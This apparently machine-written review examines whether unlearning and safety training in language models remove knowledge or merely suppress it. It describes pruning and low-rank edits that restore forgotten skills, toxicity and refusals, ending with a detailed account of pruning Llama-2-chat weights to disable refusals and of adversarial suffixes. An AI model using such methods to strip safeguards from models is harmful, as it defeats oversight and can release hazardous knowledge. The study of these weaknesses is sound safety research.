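# Restoring Unlearned or Suppressed Knowledge by Pruning and Low-Rank Weight Changes

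## What pruning and low-rank changes are, and why they can test unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, want to use it on private data, copyrighted text and hazardous science, because retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted text usually costs too much. A related method, safety training, trains a model further so that it refuses harmful requests. When a model stops giving the unwanted answer after either process, the knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the model but suppressed.

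Researchers have tried to test unlearning by making small changes inside the model and checking what knowledge returns. Pruning sets chosen parts of the model to zero. A low-rank change adds a simple, highly regular pattern to one of the model's grids of numbers, or subtracts one from it.

### Weights, neurons and rank

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes those lists through a stack of layers. Much of the computation in a layer is multiplying these lists by weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers learned in training. Multiplying an input list $x$ by a matrix $W$ gives the output list $Wx$. Each output number is a weighted sum of all the input numbers, with the weights taken from one row of $W$.

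A single number in the grid is a weight. A neuron is one unit of the layer, together with the row of weights that feeds it. Several papers on pruning use "neurons" to mean single weights, but a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 4,096 neurons and almost 16.8 million weights.

Rank measures how many independent rows a matrix has. Multiplying every entry of a column of numbers $b$ by every entry of a row of numbers $a$ gives a full-sized matrix in which every row is a multiple of $a$, so its rank is one. A sum of $r$ such products has rank at most $r$. A rank-one change to the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can be specified with 8,192 numbers, while an arbitrary change takes 16.8 million.

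So a change can be small in its rank or in the number of weights it alters. A rank-one change may alter every weight in the matrix a little. Changing only the 4,096 weights on the diagonal alters about 0.02% of the matrix, but that change can have the highest possible rank.

*LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced low-rank adaptation, made low-rank changes into a training method. It freezes the original weights and trains only a low-rank correction, the LoRA adapter. *BaLoRA* (2026), which describes a later variant, gives the layer's output in a form that comes to

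$$y = Wx + BAx,$$

where $A$ has only $r$ rows, $B$ has only $r$ columns, and $r$ is far smaller than either side of $W$. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first, and afterwards the product $BA$ can merge into $W$ by simple addition. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of weights to train by a factor of 10,000.

### How unlearning and safety training change a model

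Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define the goal of unlearning by the model's behaviour. The training data divide into a forget set, which the model should unlearn, and a retain set, on which its behaviour should stay the same. Ideally, the model then acts like one trained only on the retain set. The simplest way to approach this is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set to raise the model's error there. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish. The pruning and low-rank experiments mostly deal with gentler methods.

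*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the model's activations, the numbers that flow between layers, when the text is hazardous. One part of the training objective pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector, and another keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their old values. The training changes only three consecutive layers.

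Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes down the probability of the forget-set answers, as gradient ascent does, but with a brake. Let $r$ be the model's present probability for an unwanted answer divided by its original probability. The NPO step is then the gradient-ascent step multiplied by

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The multiplier is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable, so training stops pushing on answers that the model has already stopped giving.

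Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains a model on prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected response. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the original model as the baseline. DPO becomes a form of safety training when the preferred responses are refusals. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used it this way to compare it with unlearning.

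Zhang and colleagues derived NPO by dropping the preferred answer from DPO's objective, so unlearning and safety training are closer in mechanism than their names suggest. RMU's objective depends on activations, while NPO's and DPO's depend on the probabilities of answers. Any weights that produce the right activations or probabilities will satisfy these objectives, whether or not the knowledge is still stored.

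### Suppression and removal

When a model has passed its unlearning test, the knowledge may have been suppressed, meaning it is still in the weights but something stops it from reaching the output, or removed, meaning the weights no longer hold it. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning methods by which of the two they are meant to achieve, and puts gradient ascent and NPO under removal and RMU under suppression.

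But a method's results can differ from its aims, and Ren and colleagues review evidence that gradient ascent and its variants suppress knowledge in practice. Some of the evidence comes from a benchmark of invented authors. Before unlearning, questions about authors to be forgotten, authors to be retained and authors the model has never seen all produce similar activations. After unlearning, questions about the forgotten authors form a separate cluster, far from the other two groups. If the model had really forgotten these authors, it should treat them like authors it had never seen. Instead, it distinguishes them from the others and apparently uses them as a cue to answer badly.

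A toy model shows why the two accounts predict the same outputs after unlearning but different effects from later weight changes. Suppose a model picks the answer with the highest score, and the best wrong answer scores +0.5. A knowledge path adds +3 to the correct answer, so the model picks it. If unlearning adds a unit that contributes −3.2 to that answer on this topic, its score falls to −0.2 and the model picks the wrong answer. Deleting the unit returns the score to +3. If unlearning instead sets the knowledge path to zero, the correct answer scores 0 and the model still picks the wrong answer, but no deletion would bring back the +3.

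| What unlearning did | Knowledge path | Added unit | Score of correct answer | Score after deleting the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | +3 | −3.2 | −0.2 | +3 |
| Part removal, part suppression | +1 | −1.2 | −0.2 | +1 |
| Removal | 0 | none | 0 | 0, with no unit to delete |

Real cases may well look like the middle row. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, places weakened internal representations between behavioural suppression and true forgetting, and puts most gradient-based methods at the lowest level, suppression. In the toy model, the weakened path returns only +1, but this is still more than +0.5, so a test that records only right and wrong answers would show a full recovery.

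The added unit is a rank-one change. Let the input have two numbers, one signalling the particular fact and one signalling the general topic, both equal to 1 here. The original matrix has a row for the correct answer and a row for the wrong one. The added unit reads both inputs with weights $a = (0.5,\ 0.5)$, which gives 1, and writes to the two scores with weights $b = (-3.2,\ 0)$. Its whole effect is the product of that column and that row:

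$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-3.2\\ 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.4 & -1.6\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row on the right gives 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2, as before. But once the change has merged into the matrix, no entry equals 3 any more and there is no separate unit to delete. Setting the −1.6 to zero lifts the score to 1.4, half of what it lost. Subtracting the whole rank-one pattern restores all of it. This is one reason to try both kinds of edit: pruning suits a block that sits in a few weights, and a low-rank change suits one that spreads thinly over many. (Real layers also bend their signals between multiplications, so a real added unit is not exactly a matrix. Its effect on the layer's output still points along a single column $b$.)

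The same arithmetic applies to unlearning through a LoRA adapter. Ren and colleagues point out that such an adapter leaves the base model frozen and so cannot truly erase anything. Subtracting the adapter restores the original model exactly, so a low-rank reversal must exist. The only uncertainty is whether someone without a copy of the adapter can find it.

### Evidence that equal outputs can hide different weights

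Toy models provide little evidence about real ones. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration in real models by directly training a model to reach the ideal outcome of unlearning. They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two behaved almost identically, so by any test of outputs the bilingual model had unlearned Korean.

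Next they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle did. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same oracle, was about as slow as the oracle. All three models' outputs had matched before the Korean training, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from its old weights. An arithmetic version of the experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skill, gave a similar result. This does not show whether the weights still held nearly intact knowledge of Korean that was blocked, or only fragments that made relearning easier.

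*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that many unlearning methods suppress only the last stage of the model, which turns internal states into words. It derives a lower bound, independent of that last stage, on the information left in the internal states. For such methods, examining the activations would expose the suppression without pruning or low-rank changes.

RMU is harder to test with probes because it scrambles the activations that probes read. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer from the activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They took this as a sign that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. But the probes would also fail if the knowledge were still in the weights and the layers holding it received scrambled input, and RMU leaves the weights of all but three layers unchanged. Li and colleagues acknowledge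 that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and report that further training on the cybersecurity forget set restored performance on the cybersecurity questions.

Unlearning can be tested by changing a model's weights because forgetting may hold only at its present weights. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in a separate survey also titled *SoK*, call such forgetting shallow and want evaluations to cover nearby weights too. In their example with image classifiers, they ran recovery attacks within a fixed distance of the unlearned weights. Fine-tuning was the only approximate method that stayed close to a model retrained without the data.

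### Why deletion is better evidence than retraining

The obvious way to test unlearning by changing a model's weights is to train it further. If a few steps bring the knowledge back, the model probably never lost it. But training on hazardous biology can also teach the subject to a model that knows none of it. To reduce this uncertainty, Lee and colleagues compare against a model that never learned the material. Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning to have failed if substantial accuracy returns after training on data with little or no information about the forgotten subject.

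Deletion avoids most of this problem because it adds no new text and can only set weights to zero. In the toy model, setting the knowledge path to zero was a rank-one change. Adding the path back would reverse it, but whoever did so would have to supply the 3. A deletion supplies no such value, so whatever appears afterwards should already have been in the remaining weights. Researchers choose which weights to delete using importance scores, which estimate how much each weight matters to a behaviour, and set difference, which spares the weights that general ability also needs. However, this choice can itself carry information, a limit of the argument discussed later.

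Removing a low-rank component from a matrix is a kind of deletion, but training a LoRA adapter, which is also a low-rank change, can teach the model new information. Even a rank-one adapter on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 8,192 adjustable numbers. In principle, that is more than enough to store the answer key to a four-option test of about 1,300 questions, which takes about 2,600 bits.

Some attacks on unlearned models have already run into this problem. They adjust the numerical form of the input instead of the weights, which gives them enormous freedom. Ren and colleagues cite work in which such attacks drew out text that the model had never seen. The attack itself had supplied the answer, so the "recovery" was a false positive.

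### How the experiments keep score

The main measure of recovered knowledge is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of Li and colleagues' benchmark. It has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge rather than the most dangerous facts. As a check, Li and colleagues also tested 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these was similar to accuracy on the public set, both before and after RMU.

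Scoring treats the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's answer. A model that would refuse to answer in conversation still gets a score this way, which is useful for finding suppressed knowledge. But because scoring only compares letters, a high score doesn't prove that the model could explain anything in a usable sentence.

Small differences in the scores mean little. Li and colleagues measured Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, at 63.7% before RMU and 31.2% after. Łucki and colleagues tested the same model and a public RMU version of it, and got 64.4% and 29.9%. With 1,273 questions, the standard error is a little over one percentage point. The unlearned model's score of 29.9% is close to guessing, but about four standard errors above it.

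A second test has to show that an edit has not simply broken the model. Most of the unlearning papers use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 subjects, as their measure of utility. RMU took Zephyr-7B from 58.1% to 57.1% on it, a small price for the drop on WMDP-Bio. (The average hides some damage, since scores on virology, a harmless neighbour of the forget set, fell a great deal.)

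Experiments on safety training usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse. This rate measures compliance more than knowledge, since a model can score 100% by answering every dangerous question with confident nonsense. It is therefore even more important to report a utility test with this rate than with WMDP-Bio.

Models start from different heights and fall by different amounts, so raw scores are hard to compare. A fairer figure is recovery as a share of the lost score:

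$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{score after the edit}-\text{score after unlearning}}{\text{original score}-\text{score after unlearning}}.$$

When Łucki and colleagues tested pruning on the RMU model, its WMDP-Bio accuracy rose from 29.9% to 54.0%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Pruning therefore recovered 24.1 of the 34.5 lost points, or 70%. Unlearning may have removed the knowledge behind the remaining 30%, or pruning may have left part of what blocks that knowledge in place or damaged some of the knowledge itself.

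## Small models in which a hidden skill could be checked

The toy model with its +3 and −3.2 shows what suppression would look like, but it is not a trained network. In 2023 and 2024, researchers looked for suppression in trained networks. They chose models small enough, or tasks simple enough, that they could tell which skill a model had before further training seemed to remove it.

### Counting letters (2023)

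Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what happens to a model's existing skills during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a narrower task. They used two kinds of model. For the first, they wrote a short program that counts the letter *a* in a string and used a tool called Tracr to compile it directly into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The second learned to count through ordinary training. It had about three million weights in six blocks, and its training strings came from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that expand symbols at random into longer strings. Each string began with markers for a task and a letter, such as "count" and "a", and ended with the correct answer.

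The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds to count the letter *b* instead. They planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data by giving every string exactly one more *b* than *a*'s. A model that could already count *a*'s could therefore answer correctly on these strings by counting the *a*'s and adding one.

The grammar-trained models relied on the shortcut. One of them had done 99.9% of its original counting practice on *a*'s, and 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at a small learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) reduced its accuracy at counting them from 100% to 2.3%. It counted *b*'s correctly on 99.9% of strings with the shortcut and 0% of strings without it, so it appeared to have lost the ability to count *a*'s without really learning to count *b*'s.

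To find out whether the old skill was still there, the researchers scored parts of the model by how much their deletion should help with counting *a*'s. If $L$ is the model's error on that task and $w$ is a single weight, setting $w$ to zero changes the error by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx -\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

Removing the weights with the largest positive product $w\,\partial L/\partial w$ should therefore reduce the error most. In the grammar-trained models, the researchers added up the products over each row of a weight matrix and deleted whole neurons in a single step, with no retraining.

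Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*'s in models fine-tuned at the small learning rate, and performance on the fine-tuned task fell as that ability returned. Each row in this network has at most 768 weights, so 15 neurons hold at most 11,520, less than 0.4% of the model. In the compiled model, deleting one weight raised accuracy at counting *a*'s by more than 60%. Jain and colleagues also checked that this model still gave a range of answers after the deletion, because a broken model that always outputs one common number can get a misleadingly high score.

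They called the deleted part a wrapper. If $f$ is the original skill, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is a small transformation. Here $f$ counts the *a*'s and $g$ adds one. Given a string with twelve *a*'s, a model with an active wrapper would count them correctly but answer thirteen. The researchers used the term only when they could identify specific neurons or layers, usually in the second half of the network, that seemed to carry out $g$.

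Linear probes supported this account. In most of the fine-tuned models, a probe could still recover the number of *a*'s from the activations of intermediate blocks, even though the model no longer output that number.

### When the skill really was gone

Fine-tuning did not always produce a wrapper. In the compiled model, deleting one weight helped restore the counting skill only if the fine-tuning data had contained the shortcut. Without the shortcut, the old skill was less useful for the new task. A high enough learning rate also damaged the skill itself. After fine-tuning at the highest rate, the compiled model did not recover its counting skill when the researchers retrained it gently on the original task.

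A second compiled model found the fifth-largest letter in a string by first sorting the letters. Fine-tuning distorted the sorting step at every learning rate except the smallest. These failures make the successful recoveries more convincing because they show that the tests don't always find a hidden skill. They also show that "fine-tuning only adds a wrapper" was already too strong a claim in 2023.

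In the main experiments, the model lost the old skill as a side effect of learning a new task. In a variant closer to unlearning, the researchers trained the model to give the number of *b*'s whenever it was asked to count *a*'s. Retraining restored the correct counts about as quickly as in the main experiments, and faster than a model without the original skill could learn them.

They also ran a test closer to ordinary language, using models with 91 million weights trained to write children's stories on request. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing stories with a plot twist, then trained them on stories with twists again. Their control was a model whose original training data contained no twists. Their most adversarial method paired requests for a twist with stories that had none. The table shows how often the models wrote a twist when asked.

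| Retraining steps | Twist trained out | Never saw a twist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models behaved the same by this measure before retraining but differed after 30 steps of it. As in the Korean experiment, something useful survived, though it may not have been the whole skill. The story experiments used probes and retraining, so they do not show that a few deletions would have been enough to restore the skill.

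### Toxic language in GPT-2 (2024)

Two months later, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-2 medium, a model with about 355 million weights trained on real text. They used DPO to make the model less toxic and then looked for what had changed inside it.

Much of their analysis concerns the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each transformer layer that holds the neurons. Leaving out some constants, its output is

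$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i .$$

For each neuron $i$, the key vector $k_i$ is the row of weights that feeds it. The function $\sigma$ passes positive inputs through and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. When the neuron is active, it adds its value vector $v_i$ to the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and updates. Some value vectors make particular kinds of words more likely.

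The researchers identified toxic value vectors by training a linear probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, then picking the vectors closest to the probe's direction. These vectors mostly promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting just one of them from the model's last layer lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but barely changed the weights. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between its versions before and after training (1 means that two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction). The toxic neurons fired less strongly because tiny shifts in many earlier neurons added up to an offset, which steered the running list of numbers away from the inputs that activate the toxic neurons.

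Lee and colleagues then reversed the effect by multiplying seven toxic key vectors by ten. The last column shows perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |
| After DPO, seven key vectors scaled up | 0.458 | 23.30 |

Seven key vectors contain 7,168 weights, about 0.002% of the model. The edit is also low-rank, since scaling one row of a matrix is a rank-one change.

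Scaling the key vectors by ten may have overpowered the DPO training instead of undoing it, despite the close match between 0.453 and 0.458. The scaling leaves the offset that DPO added in place and makes each neuron respond about ten times as strongly to whatever still activates it. The researchers describe this as enlarging the region of inputs that trigger toxicity, but in the formula above, scaling $k_i$ leaves the sign of $k_i\cdot x$ unchanged, so exactly the same inputs activate the neuron. (The constants left out of the formula could change this somewhat.) Scaling the same seven vectors in the original GPT-2 would help to show whether the edit overpowered the training or undid it. If that model's toxicity rose far above 0.453, the close match would be partly due to the choice of multiplier.

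Later work supports this more cautious reading. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include the lead researcher of the GPT-2 study, repeated the analysis on four models with up to eight billion weights. The team set only the most toxic neurons in each original model to the activity levels they had after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting those neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect.

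| Model | Share of DPO's effect from 256 toxic neurons |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% |

The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of them moved the model away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, so the net effect was a reduction. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the weights barely changed. The evidence therefore supports the claim that toxic machinery survives DPO, but not the claim that DPO works mainly by switching off a few toxic neurons.

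In the letter-counting models, the wrapper sat in a few neurons and could be cut out. In GPT-2, the change that blocked the behaviour was spread so thinly that there was no obvious small part to delete, and the successful edit strengthened the source of the behaviour instead. This difference matters for anyone hoping to reverse safety training by pruning. Lee and colleagues suggested that the training objective explains it. DPO penalises departures from the original model's behaviour, which favours many tiny changes, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and can make large, local ones. This hypothesis seems plausible to me, but the two experiments also differed in model, task and data.

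### A small change that acts on unsafe inputs (2024)

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (July 2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues returned to grammar-trained models of about three million weights, this time to study refusal. Each input combined operators, which stand for tasks such as "design", with operands, which stand for things such as "bicycle" or "bomb". The combination determined whether an input counted as unsafe. The researchers trained the model to carry out safe instructions and to output an empty symbol for unsafe ones. They compared three methods: training on the desired responses alone, DPO, and a form of unlearning that also makes the unwanted response less likely.

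They then subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it, concentrating on the MLPs in the last two blocks. If $W$ is an original matrix and $\Delta W$ is the change, the new output is

$$(W+\Delta W)x = Wx+\Delta W x .$$

For safe inputs, $\Delta W x$ was close to zero, so the layer behaved almost as before. For unsafe inputs it was much larger and pointed in directions that $W$ hardly ever produces, which lie in the null space of $W^\top$. The change was "minimal" in that most of its effect came from a few directions, which barely affected safe inputs. The change resembles the added unit in the toy model.

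As a result, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters of activations, which were farther apart for DPO and unlearning than for the simplest method. One direction accounted for 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs and 12% among safe ones. To test whether the weight change caused the refusals, Jain and colleagues scaled it, using $W+\alpha\,\Delta W$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 moved the clusters farther apart, and raising it above 1 made the model trained with the weakest method more resistant to attack without harming performance on safe inputs.

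The synthetic setting also let the researchers check whether the forbidden skill still worked. They had left two operator symbols out of safety training, each with exactly the same meaning as a symbol that was included. This imitates a request in a language that safety training did not cover. With these symbols, the unlearned model gave the correct forbidden output 98.5% of the time, and the DPO model 96.1%. The activations for these inputs looked like those for safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ had little effect on them.

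These figures are strong evidence of suppression, but the experiment's design made suppression likely. Eight of the ten operators used in safety training were still legitimate with some operands, so erasing those skills would have made the model worse on safe inputs. Much hazardous knowledge overlaps with ordinary science in the same way, but a specific dangerous fact may have no safe use that requires a model to keep it. The results are weaker evidence about unlearning such facts.

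### From small models to large ones

The great advantage of these experiments is that the researchers could generate new strings, count the letters themselves and check whether the recovered skill gave the right answer. This addresses the concern that the choice of deletions can itself carry information. Jain and colleagues did use correct counts to choose their neurons in 2023, but it is hard to see how deleting 15 neurons could create a counting procedure that works on new strings unless most of it was already there. Because the researchers controlled the training data, they also had models that had never learned the skill, which are rarely available for large language models.

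The main weakness of this evidence is that counting is a single rule, and the shortcut made a single correction likely. Knowledge of biology consists of many facts, which may be stored in different places in a model and affected by unlearning to different degrees. The small models don't show whether one wrapper could cover all these facts, or whether the number of neurons to delete would stay small as the amount of knowledge grew.

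Jain and colleagues also looked for their 2024 findings in Llama 2 and Llama 3, open models with seven and eight billion weights. They found similar clusters, and in Llama 2 they found a weight change that pointed largely away from the original matrix's outputs. But Meta had not released a version of Llama 2 that was trained to follow instructions but not given safety training. The researchers therefore had to compare the chat model with the raw pretrained one, and the difference between those two includes the effects of learning to converse as well as learning to refuse.

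Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, raised a more direct challenge. In five Llama and Qwen models with up to seven billion weights, they extracted the main directions of the weight change made by alignment training. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new change that lay along those directions. This made both kinds of training more effective than keeping the part along random directions. When they trained on a mixture of both and removed the alignment directions from the resulting weight change, harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability. They also found that harmful and harmless prompts produced overlapping activations, which is hard to reconcile with the clean clusters in the smaller models.

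The two sets of results do not directly contradict each other, because a direction can be essential to refusal and also matter for other things. Pruning experiments on Llama 2 have found small sets of weights on which refusals depend. Ponkshe and colleagues also ran a version with safety data only, but they started from raw pretrained models, which probably learned general question answering from the same data. Still, their findings make it unsafe to assume that safety training in a large model is separate from the model's other abilities and could be removed without harming them.

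Fine-tuning can also damage skills in large models without producing anything like a compact wrapper. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), training Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights, on medicine improved its medical answers but sharply reduced its accuracy in mathematics. The researchers attribute such losses to collateral changes that build up in directions other skills need. Their method tries to recover the lost skills by editing the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, with no further training. However, it uses the original model's weights as well as the fine-tuned ones, so a successful repair could bring back information that the fine-tuned model no longer held. The letter-counting models were pruned without using the original weights.

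## Pruning the weights behind refusal in Llama 2

A few deletions had been enough in the letter-counting models, but GPT-2 had no obvious part to delete. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) moved from small networks to full-sized chat models. They pruned the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-chat, which are now old, because Meta had published the weights and had given the models extensive safety training.

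Refusal is also harder to isolate than counting. To turn down a request for five steps to commit fraud, a model has to understand that the user wants a list of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal, and compose a suitable reply. Deleting the weights that handle English would also stop the refusals, but it would break the model. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for weights that matter to refusal and to little else. Their basic method deletes single weights, which the paper calls "neurons". They also ran a parallel experiment on low-rank components and tested whether freezing the critical weights protects a model.

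### Scoring each weight

The main importance score comes from *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018), which introduced it for pruning image classifiers before training. Deleting each weight separately and measuring the effect would take one run over the data per weight, which is impractical for billions of weights. The SNIP score estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes as each weight changes.

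For a prompt and a response, Wei and colleagues define the error as $L(x)=-\log p(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt})$, so it is low when the model finds the response probable. The score of a weight $W_{ij}$ on a dataset $D$ is then

$$I(W_{ij})=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

The product inside the bars is, apart from its sign, Jain and colleagues' first-order estimate of how much the error changes when a weight is set to zero. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and the gradient on some refusal is −0.2, zeroing the weight should raise the error by 0.1, which makes that refusal about 10% less probable. The weight's score is 0.1.

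If the gradient were +0.2, zeroing the weight would make the refusal more probable, but the score would still be 0.1 because the absolute value discards the direction of the effect. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr wanted this because a weight with a large effect in either direction was worth keeping for training. It is a drawback when looking for the weights that cause refusal, and later pruning work kept the sign. However, Wei and colleagues take the absolute value for each example before averaging, which has the advantage that a weight's effects don't cancel out when it makes one refusal more probable and another less probable.

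The estimate is linear and assumes that only one weight is removed. If two weights are redundant with each other, both may get low scores even though deleting both would do a lot of damage. Pruning deletes millions of weights together, so the scores only identify candidates, and the evidence comes from deleting them and observing how the model behaves.

Wei and colleagues also tried the Wanda score, from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. It needs no gradient. It multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the input that the weight usually receives:

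$$I(W_{ij})=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

where $X_j$ collects the values of input $j$ over the dataset. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 50 scores 5, and a weight of 2 on an input of size 1 scores only 2. The Wanda score estimates how much the output of one layer would change, whether or not that change reaches the final answer. SNIP did slightly better in early trials, so the main experiments use it.

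### Sparing the weights that other abilities need

Both scores depend on the data used to compute them. For safety, Wei and colleagues used AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. They set aside 100 instructions for testing, gave the other 420 to the 7B model, and collected its refusals. A second version of this dataset contains only the opening judgement of each refusal, such as "I am sorry". For utility, they used Alpaca-Cleaned, a set of ordinary instructions with answers, after filtering out anything related to safety. They computed each score from a sample of 128 prompts and responses.

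They then ranked the weights within each row of each matrix, once by safety score and once by utility score. If $S^s(q)$ is the top $q$% for safety and $S^u(p)$ the top $p$% for utility, the weights to prune are the set difference

$$S(p,q)=S^s(q)-S^u(p).$$

For example, if weights 2, 5 and 7 in a row of ten score highest for safety and weights 2, 3 and 9 score highest for utility, the method prunes 5 and 7. Weight 2 matters just as much to refusal, but the method keeps it because ordinary answers also depend on it. Because the method ranks weights within each row, no neuron can lose more than $q$% of its incoming weights.

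The set difference was essential for preserving the model's general abilities. When Wei and colleagues pruned the top safety weights without it, the 7B model stopped refusing altogether, but its average accuracy on six standard tasks fell from 58% to about 35%. That is no better than guessing, which would average 37.5% because three of the tasks offer two possible answers and three offer four.

### What happened to the refusals

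Wei and colleagues measured attack success on the 100 test instructions in three ways. The plain test used the normal chat format and a system prompt, which is the set of instructions a developer puts before a conversation. The suffix test dropped the system prompt and added a string of characters optimised beforehand to weaken refusals. The sampling test dropped both the system prompt and the chat format, drew five answers to each request, and counted the attack as successful if any of the five answers succeeded.

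The unpruned 7B model refused every plain request. The table shows a selection of results after pruning with the set difference.

| Model | Weights pruned | Plain | Suffix | Any of five samples | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.46% | 6% | 94% | 84% | 55% |
| 7B | 0.86% | 6% | 97% | 89% | 58% |
| 7B | 2.10% | 70% | 99% | 91% | 53% |
| 7B | 2.41% | 92% | 97% | 95% | 51% |
| 13B | 0.66% | 30% | 82% | 83% | 60% |
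| 13B | 0.93% | 16% | 92% | 91% | 60% |
| 13B | 1.72% | 96% | 98% | 92% | 54% |
| 13B | 2.15% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 53% |

Wei and colleagues summarise this as attack success close to 100% with under 3% of the weights removed and accuracy still above 50%. That describes the 13B model well but slightly overstates the results for plain requests to the 7B model, where attack success ranged from 70% to 92% at their best settings between 2% and 3%. They also searched over many pairs of thresholds and reported the best combinations, which tends to make a method look somewhat better than it is.

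The abstract in the conference proceedings describes pruning "without significantly impacting utility", where the latest version of the paper has "only mildly". In the 7B model's 92% row, accuracy is 7 points below the original 58%. The original was only about 20 points above guessing, so pruning removed roughly a third of the model's measured advantage over guessing. In the 0.86% row, accuracy doesn't fall at all, but the model still refuses 94% of plain requests. None of the reported 7B settings ended plain refusals without lowering accuracy. The six tasks are also multiple-choice, and a model can pick the likelier of two endings without being able to write a coherent page.

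When less than 1% of the weights are pruned, the models still refuse most plain harmful requests, but adversarial suffixes easily overcome these refusals. Pruning doesn't account for all of this effect in the 7B model, because the suffixes were optimised partly on Llama 2 models and already had some effect before pruning. The 13B model gives clearer evidence. The same suffixes never worked on the unpruned model, but they worked on 82% to 92% of requests after Wei and colleagues removed less than 1% of its weights.

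The rates in the sampling column are higher than single-try rates would be, because each request gets five chances to succeed. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, a rate of 89% over five tries would correspond to about 36% on a single try.

The matrices that Wei and colleagues pruned in the 7B model hold about 6.5 billion weights, so even 2.41% of them is more than 150 million. Fewer than 12,000 had been enough in the letter-counting models.

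### Where the weights are

Linear probes are another way to look for the parts of a model that handle safety. Wei and colleagues gave the 7B model 420 harmful and 420 harmless instructions and trained a separate linear classifier on each of its 1,024 attention heads, the units that move information between words. About half the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy, and the least accurate reached 78%.

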